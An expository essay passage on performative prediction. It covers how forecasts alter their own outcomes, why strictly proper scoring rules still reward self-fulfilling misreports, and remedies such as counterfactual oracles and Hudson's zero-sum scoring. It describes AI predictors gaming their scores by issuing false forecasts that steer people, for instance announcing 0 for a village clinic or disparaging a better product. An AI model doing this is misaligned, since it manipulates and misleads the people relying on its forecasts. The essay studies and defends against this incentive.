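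For example, suppose a founder's project has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10, a 10 percent chance of gaining nothing and a 30 percent chance of losing 30. Its expected value is 6 − 9 = −3, so she should drop it. If she refuses to think about the loss and spreads its probability over the other two outcomes, she estimates the chance of success at 86 percent and the expected value at 8.6. She then goes ahead without preparing for a loss she could have foreseen.

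The writer bases the essay's claim on personal experience and observations of other people, and says that it has no rigorous justification. The essay is also mainly about human minds, in which fear and hope may distort forecasts in ways that a machine's training would not.

An agent with limited time also cannot give every future equal attention, and MuZero depends on ignoring most possible moves. The founder's mistake was to treat the future she had ignored as improbable. A program that stops examining a line of play because it looks bad can record that it hasn't finished, and return to the line if the alternatives turn out worse.

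Decision-focused learning goes further by letting the goal change the forecast. The prediction of 20 for an option worth 10 is harmless only while the agent has the goal that produced it. This matters when several people use the same predictor, like the two hospitals whose guardrails had thresholds of 1 and 10 percent. If a designer trains the predictor only for the 10 percent threshold, then for an update with a true risk of 3 percent, predictions of 0.1 percent and 9 percent are equally good, since both allow the update. But a prediction of 0.1 percent would lead the stricter hospital to install an update it should refuse.

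## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Some forecasts change the events they are about. A distorted forecast of an update's risk may lead a hospital to install the update, but it doesn't change the risk. A forecast of heavy traffic, however, sends drivers to other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes a law review article by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that credit scores can create the financial distress they are meant to indicate. A low score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes insolvency more likely.

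Machine learning researchers call a prediction that changes what it predicts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a two-step cycle in which engineers fit a model to data and releasing the model then changes the data. A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes it true or truer, and self-defeating if announcing it makes it false.

An AI that only predicts can still affect the world through the people who read its forecasts. Developers who reward it for accuracy may also be rewarding it for making events easier to forecast.

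### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if no other report gives a forecaster a better average score than her real probability does, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one.

Squared error, which meteorologists call the Brier score, is strictly proper. A forecast of p costs (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected error is

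q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last part, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster controls only (p − q)², so she should announce q. When rain has probability 0.3, an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0.

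Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. One example is a rule under which a forecaster who reports a probability p loses 1 − p when it rains and p when it doesn't. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.3, she loses 0.42 on average by reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 by reporting 0, which is her best option. The logarithmic score, which measures surprise and which developers use to train base models, is strictly proper.

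### A false forecast with a better score

Now suppose a village is raising money for a clinic, and people give more readily to projects they expect to succeed. If a forecaster announces a probability p that the village will reach its target, the true probability becomes

q = 0.1 + 0.5p

The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is correct once people have heard it, is 0.2.

| Forecast | Probability after the announcement | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected squared error |
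|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.0001 | 0.1539 | 0.154 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |

The forecaster gets the best score by announcing 0, even if it has nothing against clinics, because failure is easier to predict than an uncertain result. This forecast is false, since the village still has a 10 percent chance, and announcing it halves the chance the village would have had after an honest forecast.

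The row for 0.18 shows why even a small misreport improves the score. Moving slightly away from the self-consistent forecast adds only 0.0001 to the penalty for inaccuracy, but reduces the total by 0.0061 by making the event more predictable. For small misreports, the added penalty grows with the square of the misreport, while the reduction grows in proportion to its size. The logarithmic score still rewards misreporting, even though its penalty for a forecast of 0 is unlimited if the event happens. Under that rule, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.05, after which the event has a 13 percent chance of happening in the village.

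Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case in which the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. They also show that if the influence of forecasts on events is smooth and varies at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

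They also limit how bad the misreporting can be. Let L be the largest change in the event's probability per unit of change in the forecast, which is 0.5 for the clinic. For a yes/no event and squared error, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|

and if L is below 1, its distance from the self-consistent forecast p* satisfies

|p − p*| ≤ L / (1 − L) × |p − 1/2|

For a forecast of 0 about the clinic, these limits are 0.25 and 0.5, and the actual distances are 0.1 and 0.2. For other events with the same L, the distances can be arbitrarily close to the limits. Even if the forecast's influence were weak, with q = 0.1 + 0.2p, the forecaster would still do best to announce 0, although the event would then have a 10 percent chance.

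In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, the best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast. Each distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. The patterns were artificial, so the figures don't measure how much real forecasts influence outcomes.

For yes/no events, a designer who knows a limit on how much the prediction can influence the event can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the misreporting as small as she likes. But such a rule makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can eliminate the error.

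Some events have several self-consistent forecasts. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Under their formula for how readers respond, an AI that minimized expected squared error would announce that a run was certain. The probability of a run would then be about 0.95, and the expected error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

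### The Predict-O-Matic

These calculations assume that the forecaster chooses its forecasts for the scores they will earn, but a trained network may not do this. Abram Demski explored the question in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which a machine designed to forecast accurately changes the world in ways its makers didn't intend. When it forecasts that stocks will rise, for example, they rise.

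In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to the story, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that this would not happen by default, because a learning program treats data about itself like any other data. A famous stock analyst may notice that publishing a column would move the market, and look for one that would still be true after publication. This takes a step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

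Lukas Finnveden answered in the comments that whether a machine learns to make self-fulfilling forecasts depends on how it is trained. If it trains on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes used to grade them. If it makes live forecasts that its makers grade later, a training method that tries random changes and keeps whatever works will favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The effect of the usual training method for neural networks is less clear, because that method calculates each adjustment as if the forecast had no effect on the outcome.

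A company can also select for steering when it chooses between versions of a predictor. If it chose by accuracy, it would keep one that announced 0 for projects like the clinic over one that announced 0.2. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among several ways steering might arise. A network might also learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, or apply forecasting methods it learned from historical data to situations where its forecasts have effects.

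Demski pointed out that a machine can end up with self-fulfilling forecasts even if nothing searches for them. If someone often asks the machine what he will do and tends to follow the answer, the forecasts make him more predictable. The machine then learns his new habits, and its next forecasts make him more predictable still.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a small mathematical model of predictions that affect their own outcomes. Each round ends in A or B, and a machine predicts which. If it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often A occurs and predicts A at that rate, without accounting for the effect of its predictions. If it predicts A in half of all rounds, A happens in 49.5 percent of them, so its next estimate is slightly lower. If it relearned the rate from scratch each time, its predictions of A would fall from 50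 percent to about 18 percent after 100 updates and to 0.3 percent after 500. The machine shifts toward B because predictions of B are slightly more self-fulfilling, even though it never compares the results of predicting A and B.

### Forecasts for choosing between options

Sometimes no plain forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. In this simplified case, distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. A forecast of 0.9 therefore leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a forecast of 0.1 leads to no distancing and an outbreak.

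A forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each policy. For example, "There will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. This works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast affects the event. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant. If he hears that he won't enjoy one, he may go anyway but order something cheap, so the forecast still affects the meal. To prevent this, he would have to ask about each dish separately.

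Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive. Suppose a company can develop one of two products, the first with a 50 percent chance of success and the second with a 25 percent chance. The company asks a forecaster for each product's chance of success, develops the one with the higher forecast, and scores the forecaster by squared error on that product.

| Forecasts for the two products | Product developed | Chance of success | Expected squared error |
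|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | first | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | second | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by making the first product look worse than it is, but leaves the company with a worse product. The company can't discover this from the result, because the forecast for the second product was correct and nobody tests the first.

This example comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's work on decision markets, in which people bet on the results of different options and a decision-maker uses the prices to choose. Hudson reports that in 2010 they proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can make a single forecaster reliably honest enough for her to find the option she would really prefer. A symmetric rule doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others.

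### Choosing at random

Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can restore forecasters' incentive to be honest by sometimes choosing at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and she must divide each score by the probability of the option she took. For example, the company could develop the product with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other product 10 percent.

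| Forecasts | Expected squared error, unweighted | Expected squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The weights are needed because, with random choice alone, the forecaster still gains by pushing the company towards the more predictable product. They make the rarely tested product count as much as the other, so the forecaster gets a lower error by being honest.

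To do this, the company must develop the worse product a tenth of the time, which lowers its overall chance of success from 50 to 47.5 percent. Making the random choices rarer reduces this loss, but the few scores they produce must then count for much more. If the company tests an option one time in 1,000, it multiplies the resulting score by 1,000, and a machine would need a great deal of data to learn from such scores. Hudson adds that people often can't commit themselves to taking a terrible option at random. For example, a government could hardly start a war one time in 1,000 to give its forecasters a reason to be honest. Hudson also says that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

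### Paying for results

The company could instead pay the forecaster according to how well the product does. The forecaster would then want the company to choose the first product. But forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would lead to the same choice as honest ones, and so earn the same payment. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy on the chosen product. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in payment between the products, so that the forecaster can't earn more by recommending a worse one.

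This gives the forecaster a goal, which prediction-only AI was meant to avoid. The designer has to write down what the decision-maker wants, and a mistake in that description gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the wrong thing. Hudson also points out that the payment can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or whether she can report it honestly.

Another possibility is to penalise only inaccuracy and ignore unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the inaccuracy when the same forecast applies to several cases. If a forecaster announces p for n cases and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the estimate is

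(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

The second part corrects for chance differences between r and the true probability. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability of 0 for 100 clinics like the one in the village, and 10 reach their targets. The estimated inaccuracy is about 0.009. If she announces 0.2 and 20 reach their targets, the estimate is about −0.002, so the honest forecast now scores better.

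The method needs at least two outcomes for each option taken, so it can't grade a forecast of a single election. Under this method, the company's forecaster also no longer gains by disparaging the product that nobody develops, but she has no reason to be honest about it.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence people who never see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact in their counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a separate part of the system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from users. In the simplest version, the system scores only the hidden answers, so the oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers.

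Suppose the village has a 30 percent chance of reaching its target if it hears no forecast. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast, so it should announce 0.3. If people do hear the forecast, the village's chance becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the forecast is 5 percentage points too high.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard it is useful for warnings. Officials deciding whether to order distancing need to know how the outbreak would develop without distancing, and they hope their response will prevent that outcome. Such a forecast is much less useful for drivers who will all hear the same traffic report. If the oracle correctly forecasts that the side road would be empty without the report, everyone may drive there.

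If the system hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns only from that 1 percent, and users have to do without those answers. Each must stay hidden until the event is over, which could take decades for a long-range forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the quality of the answers is limited by how accurately that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

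Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting how much information an oracle's answers can contain. This rules out a long, persuasive message, but the forecast about the clinic was a single number and still halved the village's chance.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other. With two, each receives her own score minus the other's. If the company develops a less predictable product, both make larger errors but the difference between their scores stays the same, so neither gains by steering the company towards an easy forecast.

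Suppose the company trusts the more favourable forecast for each product, and Ed and Fay both give the first product a probability of 0.2 instead of their honest 0.5. The company develops the second product, which they forecast equally well, so each scores zero. If Fay gives her honest forecast instead, the company develops the first product. Her expected error is 0.25 and Ed's is 0.34, so she gains 0.09 and he loses the same amount. Ed would also lose by exaggerating. If he gives the second product a probability of 0.9 while Fay is honest, the company develops it and he loses 0.42 on average.

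Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report, the company chooses the best option and receives a truthful report about it. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of zero-sum rule can achieve that result, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

The company has to run at least two forecasters, and the proof assumes that they all know the true probabilities. If Ed knows something that Fay doesn't, the proof no longer applies. The forecasters also have little reason to be exact about options the company rejects. If both gave the second product a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.25, neither would lose anything. And a forecaster that wanted something besides a good score might accept a small loss to get it.

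Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using networks trained to consider how their forecasts affected the choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With it, both kinds of accuracy and the results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson took a network that had already learned to steer the choice and scored two slightly different forecasts from it against each other. This reduced the steering faster than removing the incentive to steer did.

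In 2025, Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data. These tests can show that a method works under known conditions, but not whether it would stop a large language model from steering the people who rely on it.

Prediction markets offer a related protection. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has only a small weight in a market, the market's forecasts end up close to self-consistent. Each trader then has little influence on the price, and therefore little influence on the event.

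### Training that ignores the effects

Developers can also train a predictor as though its forecasts had no effects. After each announcement, they observe how often the event happened and train the predictor to match that frequency. For clinics like the village's, an initial forecast of 0.5 would lead to a frequency of 0.35. Announcing 0.35 next would lead to 0.275, and the forecasts would approach 0.2. They wouldn't continue down to 0, because the training never compares the results of different announcements. The Scientist AI's training rule, which forbids rewarding a predictor for what its answers cause, removes the same incentive.

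Boeken and colleagues show that forecasts conditional on every relevant response don't change what they predict, and the predictor can reach the right answer without repeated corrections. But it can learn only about responses that people have tried.

With plain forecasts, removing a predictor's incentive to steer doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast it will reach. In the bank example, a predictor that started at 0.55 would gradually move to 0.1, and one that started at 0.65 would move to 0.9. A small difference at the start would determine whether the bank was likely to survive, without anyone having chosen the result. Kosoy's machine drifts towards B in the same way. The Scientist AI's rule allows earlier answers to affect later training data, so the rule alone doesn't prevent such drift.

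A predictor that understood its influence could work out all three self-consistent forecasts for the bank and show them to the newspaper's editors. The editors couldn't choose between 0.1 and 0.9 on accuracy, since either would be correct if published. They would have to choose based on whether they wanted the bank to survive.
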